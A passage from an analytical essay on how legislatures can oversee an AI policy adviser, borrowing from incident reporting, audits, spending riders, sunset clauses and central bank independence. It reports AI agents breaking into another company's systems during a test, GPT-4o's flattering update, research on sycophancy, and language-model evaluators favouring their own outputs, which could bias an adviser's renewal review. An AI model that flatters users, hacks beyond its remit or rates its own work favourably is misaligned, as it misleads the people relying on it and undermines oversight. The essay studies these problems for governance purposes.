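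These laws set a high threshold. Most of California's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A slanted recommendation on air pollution would fall well below the threshold, though it might count as a serious incident in Europe if someone could show that it led to deaths.

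Singer and colleagues want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and note that the state still has to decide how to sort the reports. In November 2026, the state announced further steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Employees may notice problems that no user could. For example, an engineer might see that a training change has made a model more favourable to the company's business partners. SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But late amendments narrowed this protection, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and it now covers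 only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out contractors and most other staff. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees, have had legal protection since August 2026. Neither law offers much to the engineer, because selling a model that gives slanted advice is usually legal.

### Why nobody may complain

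Suppose a slanted recommendation leads a country to adopt a particle limit that causes 600 additional deaths a year. If 3 million people die there each year, the increase is 0.02%. No doctor could identify which deaths the limit caused, and they might begin years after the committee had stopped using the adviser. A researcher who linked the deaths to the limit would still have to show that the committee would have chosen a stricter one without the advice.

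The people who read the advice are better placed to complain, but they may like bad advice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Users posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

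Public complaints worked quickly in this case because the flattery was absurd enough to be worth sharing in screenshots. A milder version of the same flaw might have drawn no protest. User ratings, another channel for complaints, had failed earlier because OpenAI trained the model on them, which taught it to avoid complaints rather than mistakes.

Experiments suggest why. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people on personal conflicts, including real ones from their own lives. Flattering responses left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing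 to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these responses as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

Unlike most people seeking advice about a quarrel, legislators have rivals who will attack a bad argument. But if each member consults the AI adviser privately, each may receive a memo that supports their existing view. Nobody then has a reason to complain, and the members may come to the debate further apart and more confident than before. An audit can detect this by comparing what the adviser tells different members, if the members let auditors see their records.

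### Which advice each method can reach

Audits work best for advice that an AI adviser gives often and that someone can check, while complaints work best when a mistake quickly hurts an identifiable person who knows the adviser made it.

| Kind of advice | Patrol | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of public comments | Good, because staff can compare a sample with the originals | Poor, because few people learn how the system summarised them |
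| Whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit | Good, because there are many similar cases | Good for wrongful refusals, poor for overpayments |
| Forecasts of tax revenue | Good, but only after the outcome is known | Poor, because an error has no obvious victim |
| Cancelling a particular grant | Fair, if the grounds for cancelling are clear | Good, because the recipient knows at once |
| A new national pollution limit | Poor, because experts disagree about the right answer | Poor, especially for people who breathe the air |

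Audits and complaints can both miss omissions. If the adviser never mentions a cheaper way to reduce pollution, the companies that would have sold the equipment won't know they lost a customer, so they won't complain, and a grader who hasn't heard of the option will think the memo is complete. Comparing the memo with other systems' advice might reveal the missing option, unless they leave it out too.

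Small errors can also go unnoticed as they add up across many decisions. An adviser might lean slightly towards approval on each of 5,000 permit applications without making any recommendation that a reviewer would call wrong. The lean would be visible only in the combined records, perhaps only after the plants were running. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that, for AI systems that act on their own, checking each action defeats the purpose of delegating, while checking overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms.

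Baum and colleagues therefore want people to set rules before the system starts work, including when it must stop and refer a matter to a human, and to revise them after inspecting the results. A committee could require its adviser to list every option it rejected, and to refer a question back to members whenever the evidence supports more than one answer. These rules would help only if the adviser recognised such questions, and the committee would again have to test whether it did.

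## Budgets, spending riders and expiry dates

When a legislature learns from an audit or a complaint that an agency has departed from the law, it often cannot correct the agency with a new law, because somebody with a veto prefers what the agency did. Budgets and expiry dates avoid part of this problem. An agency's money runs out every year and some of its legal powers end on a fixed date, so a single chamber can stop the agency by refusing to renew them. This power is of little use if the chamber would find the resulting lapse unacceptable.

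### An agency that alone knows its costs

Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) set out the classic argument that agencies get too much money. In the model, an agency wants the largest budget it can get, and only the agency knows what its work costs. It offers the legislature a quantity of work for a total price, and the legislature can take the offer or get nothing.

Suppose that *Q* units of pollution inspections are worth 10*Q* − *Q*² to the legislature and cost 4*Q*. The best quantity is 3, which is worth 21 and costs 12, a gain of 9. But the legislature would rather pay almost the full value of the inspections than have none. The agency can therefore sell it 6 units for 24, which equals both their cost and their value. The agency does twice as much work as it should, and the legislature gains nothing. An agency that cared only about its budget would stop at 5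 units, charge 25, and spend the 5 left after costs on things it doesn't need.

This result depends on the reversion point, which is what the legislature gets if it refuses the agency's offer. In Niskanen's model, that is no inspections at all. If the legislature could instead fall back on 1 unit at cost, for a gain of 5, it would reject any offer worse than that, and the agency could sell at most 5 units. If it could fall back on 3 units at cost, the agency could extract nothing.

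Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen's legislature behaves irrationally by telling the agency how much it would pay for every quantity. In their version, a committee pays a flat price per unit and chooses the quantity. If the agency knows the committee's demand, it claims each unit costs 5, and the committee orders 2.5 units, which is too few. If the committee hides its demand, the agency has to state how much it would supply at each price before it knows which price it will get. At any price, it gets the largest budget by offering all it can afford to produce, so it reveals its true costs and the committee orders 3 units.

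Niskanen recommended more use of private contractors. Miller and Moe found that a contractor with a monopoly usually serves the legislature worse than an agency does, because it wants profit rather than a large budget and will restrict output to raise its profit. The table applies both models to the inspections.

| Supplier | Units | Payment | True cost | Legislature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
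| Agency makes a final offer and wants the most output | 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Agency makes a final offer and wants the largest budget | 5 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Agency knows demand, committee picks the quantity | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Contractor knows demand, committee picks the quantity | 1.5 | 10.5 | 6 | 2.25 |
| Agency or contractor, demand hidden | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 |

The last row is the same for both suppliers only because the cost per unit doesn't change with output. If it rose with output, the contractor would again supply too little.

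Officials probably don't want large budgets for their own sake. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, compares an official who has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million on paper for tax forms with one who has $1 million and no duties. Most people would prefer the second job. Miller and Moe note that an official who values the money left over, rather than the total, behaves like the contractor they describe. If Friedman is right, a legislature should worry about paying too much for too little work, not about an agency that does too much.

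Jeffrey Banks studied two further defences, audits and counteroffers, in *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989). For example, suppose the committee wants 3 units, worth 21 in total, and knows only that their total cost is equally likely to be 12 or 15. An agency that can make a final offer will charge about 21. If the committee can make a counteroffer, it should offer 15, which the agency will accept in either case, leaving the committee with a gain of 6. If an audit would reveal the true cost, the committee would pay 13.5 on average instead of 15, so an audit is worth buying at any price below 1.5.

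The supplier of an AI adviser resembles the contractor, since it keeps whatever it does not spend. A legislature would struggle to hide its demand from the supplier because it debates its budget in public. A committee that used the supplier's own system to prepare for price negotiations might also reveal what the public debate did not, unless the contract barred the supplier from seeing the committee's records.

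The committee can, however, measure what it gets for its money more easily than Niskanen's legislature could. AI systems often give better answers when they use more computing power, and the committee can test how much better. Suppose its staff rerun 200 old questions about tax revenue and the adviser gets 80% right with one unit of computing, 88% with two and 89% with four. The committee should probably pay for two. This test works only for questions whose answers staff can check, and is little help in deciding how much computing to use on a new particle limit. A fixed monthly computing budget would still make members choose which questions matter most and keep the adviser from producing more analysis than anyone can read.

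### Riders on spending bills

An appropriations rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids or requires a particular use of money. Suppose the particle limit is 5 on the scale used earlier and the EPA proposes to raise it to 8. The House wants 2 and the Senate wants 6, so both oppose the change, but the President wants 9 and would veto a law blocking it. The chambers can instead add a rider to the EPA's annual spending bill barring the agency from using any of the money to finish the rule. The President can then save the rule only by vetoing the whole bill, which could shut down the agency and perhaps much of the government.

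Members have come to rely on riders because Congress passes fewer ordinary laws. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2017) calls large spending packages the ultimate "must pass" legislation. But if voters would blame Congress for a shutdown, the President can refuse to sign the package and wait for the chambers to drop the rider.

A rider can more easily stop an agency from acting than make it act. If Congress bans the EPA from finishing its rule, the limit stays at 5. If Congress waits until the rule is final and then bans its enforcement, the old limit would not return, and the EPA might end up enforcing no limit at all. Most riders expire with the spending law that contains them, but Copeland (2008), in *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions*, found that Congress had renewed some of them every year. The study covered bans on finishing particular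 rules, on regulating in certain areas and on enforcement, as well as clauses that made an agency wait until some condition was met.

MacDonald (2010), in *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, argues that riders produce policies that a majority of legislators prefer to those they would get otherwise, and supports this with counts of riders in spending bills. MacDonald's *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* examines riders from 1989 to 2009 that forbade regulations, and finds support for the idea that they give Congress influence under divided government, when it would otherwise have little. This is good evidence that legislators turn to riders when ordinary laws would fail, but weaker evidence about how riders affect what agencies do. A rider may forbid something the agency had no plans to do, and an agency that expects a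 rider may drop a rule before anyone writes one.

A rider can also affect much more than its wording covers. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The clause did not mention research, but Congress also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had been spending on gun research. The CDC then funded very little such research for about two decades.

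A legislature could use riders to ban particular uses of AI. After the humanities grants were cancelled, for example, Congress could have barred agencies from spending money to cancel a grant because an AI system had flagged it, unless an official had read the application. Auditors enforce riders by tracing payments. This is easy when an agency buys a separate system for recognising faces, but much harder with a general-purpose adviser, because one subscription covers both summarising comments and ranking grants, and a free account produces no invoice. The ban should therefore apply to the official's action rather than the purchase of software. The spending law funds the official's salary, so an official who cancelled a grant in the forbidden way would be misusing public money even if the software was free.

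### How an expiry date moves the burden of acting

Ending a programme created by a permanent law requires the House, the Senate and the President to agree. If the law has a sunset clause, all three must instead agree to keep the programme. Suppose each independently has a 70% chance of favouring it, and they don't bargain. A permanent programme has a 97% chance of surviving, because it ends only if all three oppose it. A sunset clause lowers that chance to 34%.

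An expiry date can also undo the advantage an agency gains by acting first. In the earlier example, an agency moved the limit from 5 to 8, and the change was safe because the President would veto any return to 5. If the law expires and no limit replaces it, policy goes back to 14, which all three think is too lax. They can then agree on anything from 4 to 9, including the original 5. However, there may be no limit while they argue, and they may still settle on 8 or 9.

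In practice the three bargain, and whoever cares least about the programme can demand the most for renewing it. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors, though nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing them. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the unfinished renewal to press for a special session on other matters, including a bill on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and the legislature renewed the board but did not pass the toilet bill.

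### What expiry dates have achieved

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Under these laws, agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a great deal of legislators' and officials' time, and the agencies that closed were mostly small boards.

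Texas kept its system of expiry dates and reviews most agencies every 12 years. It has abolished roughly 40 since 1977 and merged about 50 others. More often, the legislature renews an agency but changes its powers or management. The deadline seems most useful for making legislators look at agencies they would otherwise ignore. These figures don't show how many of the closures and reforms would have happened anyway.

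Many of Congress's expiry dates are weaker, because funding can continue after they pass. An "authorization of appropriations" is guidance to the committees that write spending bills on how much money lawmakers have in mind for a programme. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 that had lapsed before fiscal year 2026. Congress still provided $494 billion for activities connected with 512 of them. The office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* counted 1,108 lapsed authorizations and $510 billion in such funding. ExecutiveGov, summarising an earlier edition, reports that about 44% of lapsed authorizations had expired more than ten years before.

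Lawmakers can ignore these expiry dates because missing them has little effect. The law that created the programme usually remains in force, and the chambers often waive their rules against funding activities without a current authorization. If lawmakers don't renew the authorization, the programme still gets a budget much like last year's, so its opponents gain nothing from the expiry and its supporters have no reason to accept a review.

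Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress gave it an expiry date in 2008 and a new one at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Congress generally made its changes to the law when renewing it. In 2024, for example, Congress wrote into law the FBI's procedures for searching the collected messages for information about Americans. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The deadline probably contributed to the fall, but the 2024 law does not account for all of it, because the FBI had already adopted the procedures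 internally.

Section 702 was next due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress postponed the date to June 12, but Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass another short extension on June 11. The authority then lapsed for the first time. Some members wanted the government to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. Other obstacles had little to do with surveillance. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* reports that Democrats refused any extension while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting director of national intelligence, and that President Trump, after urging an extension, said he would oppose one unless Congress linked it to an election bill. If Section 702 had been permanent, neither of these disputes could have ended it.

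Surveillance continued after the repeal, however. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued before the repeal remain valid until they expire. A special court had approved the latest orders for one year on March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government reported 349,823 targets in 2025.

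The nine extra months protect the country from a sudden loss of intelligence, but they also let Congress miss its deadline with little consequence. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that by November, supporters wanted to revive the authority through the annual defence bill. That would work like a rider, since a member who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defence bill to block the revival. Congress had still not renewed the authority by December 4.

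### When nobody believes the threat

An agency has little reason to fear closure if the legislature needs its service. Suppose the service is worth 100 a year when the agency follows the law and 85 when it doesn't. If the legislature closes the agency and needs two years to build an obedient replacement, it loses 170 and then gains 15 a year, so recovering the loss takes more than 11 years. If a replacement could take over within a month, the legislature would lose about 7 and recover it in about six months. The strength of the threat therefore depends more on how quickly the legislature can replace the agency than on how badly the agency has behaved.

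Intelligence agencies are hard to replace. HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Democrats on the House intelligence committee, reports that 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief draw on Section 702. That reliance makes a permanent end to the programme hard to imagine. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If a legislature lets a power expire, the executive may look for another legal basis for it.

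Agencies can also make themselves hard to close by winning supporters. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied this in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of three American departments between 1862 and 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when politicians let it follow its own aims even if they would have preferred something else. This differs from discretion, which the legislature grants and can take back. Carpenter found that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained autonomy by building a reputation for work that nobody else could do and by finding allies in many different groups. For example, farmers of both parties wanted mail delivered to their homes, so politicians who opposed the Post Office lost votes. The Interior Department built no comparable reputation and remained weaker.

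The Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, once got around a rider this way. In 1907 Congress added a clause to a farm spending bill that barred presidents from creating forest reserves in six western states. Gifford Pinchot, the service's chief, and his staff drew up proclamations for about 16 million acres of new reserves in those states, and President Theodore Roosevelt issued them before signing the bill. The rider applied only to future reserves. Three departments are too few to show how often agencies gain this kind of autonomy, but the history explains why some can survive hostile legislators and others can't.

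An AI system can acquire supporters without anyone planning it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, and many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its manner, which had drawn complaints of flattery a few months earlier. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

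OpenAI owned the model and had a newer one ready, but still could not withdraw it when it wanted to. A legislature might find it harder to withdraw an AI adviser, because the adviser's supporters would include the legislature's own members and staff. However, OpenAI did withdraw the model six months later, after most people had moved to other models. Attachment to an AI system may fade faster than loyalty to a government department, which also has buildings, employees and a legal basis.

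The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows a different kind of dependence, that of a government on its AI supplier. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's systems in February 2026, most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon and some others got six months. The Pentagon needed this time even though the dispute had begun there and it was the department that most wanted to punish the company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude during strikes on Iran that began the day after the order. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order, a legal remedy that an agency facing a budget cut would lack.

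Still, this dependence was limited. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order, and six months is a short time to replace a system used in military operations. Competition between suppliers lets a government credibly threaten to switch, which it can rarely do with an agency. But the threat becomes less credible with each year that staff spend writing instructions for one system, connecting databases to it and learning how it behaves.

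### Fixed terms and fresh approvals

A fixed-term contract gives an AI adviser a sunset clause, but it must specify what happens if the legislature does nothing. If the contract renews automatically, the expiry date will have as little effect as a lapsed authorization. If the service stops, members may renew a poor adviser because they have a budget to pass the next week. A better arrangement is to transfer the work to a second supplier that already handles, say, a tenth of it. Keeping a second supplier costs more, but its staff know the legislature's records and could take over in weeks.

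Suppliers also set expiry dates. Developers retire old models when they choose, so a committee could lose a carefully tested adviser halfway through the contract. The contract should require the supplier to keep the approved model available for the whole term.

A legislature could also require fresh approval for each new model, instead of setting a fixed date on which permission to use the adviser ends. The old model would stay in use until members approved its replacement. This rule would prevent a supplier from winning approval for one system and then providing another. It would also require the supplier to prove that the new model was better, whereas with automatic updates the burden of proof would fall on critics.

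Approvals risk becoming routine. If a supplier replaces its model every three months and a proper review takes two months, reviewers will spend two-thirds of their time on a single adviser. Congress has coped with too many expiry dates by waiving them, and a committee would probably do the same. It could instead reserve full reviews for advice on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as national pollution limits, and use only a standard set of test questions when the system just summarises comments. It would also need to allow urgent security fixes immediately and review them afterwards, since waiting can leave a known flaw in place.

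### Who writes the renewal review

Before each Texas review, the agency submits an evaluation of itself. Staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then conduct their own review and publish a report, and the commission holds a public hearing. Legislators therefore don't rely only on the agency's account of why it should continue to exist.

A committee that relied on an AI adviser could lose this separation without noticing. Its staff might ask the adviser to summarise the year's complaints, compare itself with a rival and draft the report, as they would for any other subject. This could distort the review even if the adviser had no desire to survive. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tended to rate their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. An adviser might likewise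 favour its own memos over a rival's.

Having the rival system write the review would replace that bias with a commercial one, since the rival's supplier would gain from a bad report. People should write the conclusions, working from records that neither system has summarised. The committee therefore needs some staff who can still do the work themselves, and it may have none left after a few years of relying on the adviser.

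The committee can test whether it could leave the supplier by switching the adviser off for two weeks each year, on dates the staff do not choose. If the work slows down but its quality holds up, the committee knows roughly how much slower it would be without the supplier. If the staff cannot produce a budget estimate, the committee can no longer credibly threaten to leave, and the supplier probably knows that from how often the staff use the system.

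## Independent central banks: narrow mandates and published reasoning

Annual budgets and expiry dates help a legislature control an agency, but most rich democracies have chosen to give up such control over interest rates. Their central banks set rates without asking permission, usually fund themselves from their own earnings, and have leaders whom politicians cannot easily dismiss. The usual explanation is that elected politicians would be tempted to misuse the power to set rates, and would be worse off for having it. Superior knowledge does not explain the arrangement, since a finance ministry could hire the same economists.

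### Why nobody believes a promise of low inflation

Robert Barro and David Gordon set out the standard argument in 1983, building on work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be, so they rely on the rate they expect, *π*<sup>e</sup>. If actual inflation, *π*, turns out higher, wages are worth less than planned and firms hire more people. Output, *y*, then rises above its normal level, *y*₀:

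*y* = *y*₀ + (*π* − *π*<sup>e</sup>)

The government wants output to exceed its normal level by *k*, perhaps because an election is near. Its loss is

*λ*(*y* − *y*₀ − *k*)² + *π*²

where *λ* measures how much it cares about output compared with inflation.

With *λ* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, the government would like output 4% above normal. If it promises zero inflation and people believe it, keeping the promise gives it a loss of 8. Once wages are fixed, however, it can create 1.33% inflation, which raises output by the same amount and reduces the loss to about 5.3.

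The public can work this out too, so it won't believe the promise. If people expect inflation of *π*<sup>e</sup>, the government's best choice is *λ*(*π*<sup>e</sup> + *k*)/(1 + *λ*). Their expectations are correct only if this equals *π*<sup>e</sup>, which happens when inflation is *λk*, or 2%. Output is then no higher than normal, and the loss is 12. If the government chose zero inflation while people expected 2%, output would fall 2% below normal and the loss would rise to 18.

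Everyone in this model has the same information, so better advice would not help. The government needs a way to bind itself. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. A banker with *λ* = 0.1 lowers inflation to 0.4% without changing average output.

The drawback of Rogoff's banker is a weaker response to shocks that nobody foresaw when wages were set. If a shock would cut output by 3%, the government would let inflation rise by an extra point and limit the fall to 2%. The banker would let output fall by 2.7%. The table adds up both effects, using the government's own loss function and assuming that shocks have a standard deviation of 3%.

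| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Fall in output after a 3% shock | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, *λ* = 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 15.0 |
| Banker, *λ* = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 12.0 |
| Banker who ignores output, *λ* = 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 12.5 |
| Banker, *λ* = 0.5, with a penalty for inflation | 0% | 2.0% | 11.0 |

The best central banker in Rogoff's model is therefore stricter on inflation than the government, but does not care about inflation alone. This is an exception to the ally principle, which holds that a legislature should prefer agents who share its aims. Here the legislature gains by choosing an agent whose aims differ, because it needs to guard against its own temptation to inflate.

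The last row is Carl Walsh's 1995 proposal, in which the banker shares the government's preferences but is penalized for each point of inflation. A penalty of 2*λk*, or 4 units of loss per point, exactly cancels the temptation to surprise people with inflation and leaves the response to shocks unchanged. New Zealand came closest to adopting this proposal. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the central bank's governor agreed on a public inflation target, and the minister could have the governor dismissed for missing it. When inflation rose above the agreed range of 0% to 2% in the mid-1990s, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and a new agreement raised the upper limit to 3%.

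Bennett McCallum had already objected that a contract only moves the problem, because a government that is tempted to create surprise inflation is also tempted not to enforce the penalty. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), argued that central bankers don't try to push output above normal because they can see that doing so leads only to inflation. If he is right, *k* is zero for them and there is no bias to correct. The case for independence would then rest on keeping monetary policy away from politicians who do try. White House tapes, for example, record President Nixon pressing the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election.

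### Choosing the goal and choosing the instruments

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) distinguished two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it chooses its own target, such as 2% inflation rather than 4%, and instrument independence if it chooses how to reach the target, for instance by raising interest rates. The inflation-bias argument supports only instrument independence. A legislature can choose the target and still bind itself, provided it cannot quietly change the target after people have agreed on wages.

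| Central bank | Goal in law | Who chose the number | Who can change the legal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | The Fed, which adopted 2% in 2012 | Congress, by an ordinary law |
| European Central Bank | Price stability first, then support for the EU's general economic policies | The bank itself, at 2% since 2021 | All EU member states, by amending a treaty |
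| Bank of England | Price stability first, then support for the government's economic policy, including growth and jobs | The Treasury, at 2% since 2003 | Parliament, by an ordinary law |

The British arrangement most clearly separates choosing an inflation target from setting interest rates to meet it. The Treasury must restate the target at least once a year, and the Bank of England sets the rates. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point in either direction, the bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the bank will do about it. Legislators can judge that letter without being able to set interest rates themselves.

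The Fed has more freedom because its law gives it several goals without ranking them. When inflation and unemployment are both too high, the Fed has to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other. That is a choice about *λ*, and elected politicians might reasonably want to make it themselves.

### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may legitimately give power to people whom voters cannot remove. Tucker argues that independence requires more than expertise. The legislature must be able to state a goal that others can monitor, and the public's preferences about that goal should be fairly settled. Politicians must have real difficulty keeping their own promises, since otherwise an agency under political control would do. There must be good reason to expect the agency's instruments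 to work, and there must be outside experts who can judge its performance. The agency should not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values.

Tucker adds rules for the agency's design. The legislature should write down the agency's purposes, powers and limits, who makes its decisions, and the procedure they must follow. The agency should publish the principles it will follow within those limits, and enough information for legislators to judge both its decisions and the arrangement itself. The law should also settle in advance what happens when the agency reaches the limits of its powers in a crisis.

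Setting interest rates meets these conditions fairly well. Central banks' purchases of government bonds after the 2008 financial crisis meet them less well, because the purchases raised the prices of assets that richer people mostly own. The EPA's limit on fine particles meets them even less well, because although outside epidemiologists can check the science, the public has no settled view of how much a year of healthy life is worth in higher electricity bills.

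### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), who compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's legal and political independence and plotted the scores against average inflation. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand, near the bottom of the scale, averaged about 8%. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, which matches the Barro–Gordon model's prediction of lower inflation with no loss of average output.

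Sixteen countries are a small sample, and they did not get independent central banks at random. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, for example, may have wanted both an independent bank and low inflation. Adam Posen argued that opposition to inflation from banks and other financial firms produces both. When Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) controlled for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade, independence no longer explained much of the difference in inflation.

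Central banks that are independent in law are also not always independent in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that in developing countries, legal independence was a poor predictor of inflation, and how often the governor was replaced was a better one. Several studies found that countries with independent central banks lost at least as much output as others when they brought inflation down. If independence works by making promises credible, they should have lost less, because people would have expected the banks to succeed.

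Inflation peaked in 2022 at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain. These peaks are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because the theory concerns average inflation, and even a perfectly credible bank would have let prices rise somewhat after a large shock to energy and supply chains. Independence probably helps keep inflation low, but the 1993 correlation almost certainly overstates how much a new law could achieve in a country whose politicians and voters have not changed.

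### What happened when the Fed's transcripts became public

An independent agency has to explain itself, because elected politicians cannot simply overrule it. It is hard to test whether doing so in public makes its experts better or just more careful, but the Fed provided an unusual opportunity. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while the Fed was under pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, most members learned that typed transcripts of every meeting were in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for everything they said from then on.

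Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had told Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this with an original dataset of what members said in meetings. Formal votes would have understated disagreement, which earlier work by Ellen Meade had found in roughly 30% of members' contributions to the policy discussion but in fewer than 8% of their votes. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair.

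Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs in the same event. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee in late 1993, from four years before the change to four years after it. They also separated each meeting's discussion of the economy, which members prepare for over several weeks, from its discussion of interest rates, in which members react to the chair, who speaks first.

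| Average change per member after publication | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | up 9.5% (weak evidence) | up 30% |
| Separate statements | down 10% (could be chance) | down 16% |
| Questions asked | down 2.5% (could be chance) | down 29% |
| Numbers cited | up 53% | up 45% |

Members gave longer, more scripted speeches with more data, and they asked each other fewer questions when discussing policy. But publication may not have caused all of these changes. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections, and central banking was becoming more technical everywhere.

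Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Editing and economic news affect both groups, but newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should change their behaviour more. It did. In the discussion of the economy, newer members used more data and covered more topics, which suggests that publication made them prepare harder. In the policy discussion that followed, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent, which suggests that publication also made them more timid.

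To weigh the two effects against each other, the study measured whose choice of topics other members later took up. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan, and the paper concludes that the gain in discipline was at least as important as the increase in conformity. That is a reasonable reading, but the study did not test whether the committee's decisions got better, and a newer member may influence the discussion without improving the choice of interest rate. The study also found no clear change in dissenting language for the committee as a whole. The decline appeared only when newer members were compared with more experienced ones.

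Some of the disagreement may have moved from meetings to private conversations. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan used to visit each governor to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) reports that from 1957 to 2013 the Fed's Washington governors cast 208 dissenting votes and the presidents of its regional banks cast 241. Between 1994 and 2013, though, only 4 of 76 dissents came from governors, and Calomiris thinks members negotiate embarrassing disagreements privately. The regional presidents have fewer chances to do that because they work in other cities. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they looked at the presidents alone, so private meetings with governors probably don't explain those results.

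The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes persistent differences among members that rarely turn into formal dissent, largely because of the chair's influence. Members who seem to care less about inflation often turn out to believe that reducing it would put more people out of work. Votes alone don't show this distinction, and legislators need it because experts should estimate the job losses but not decide how much jobs matter.

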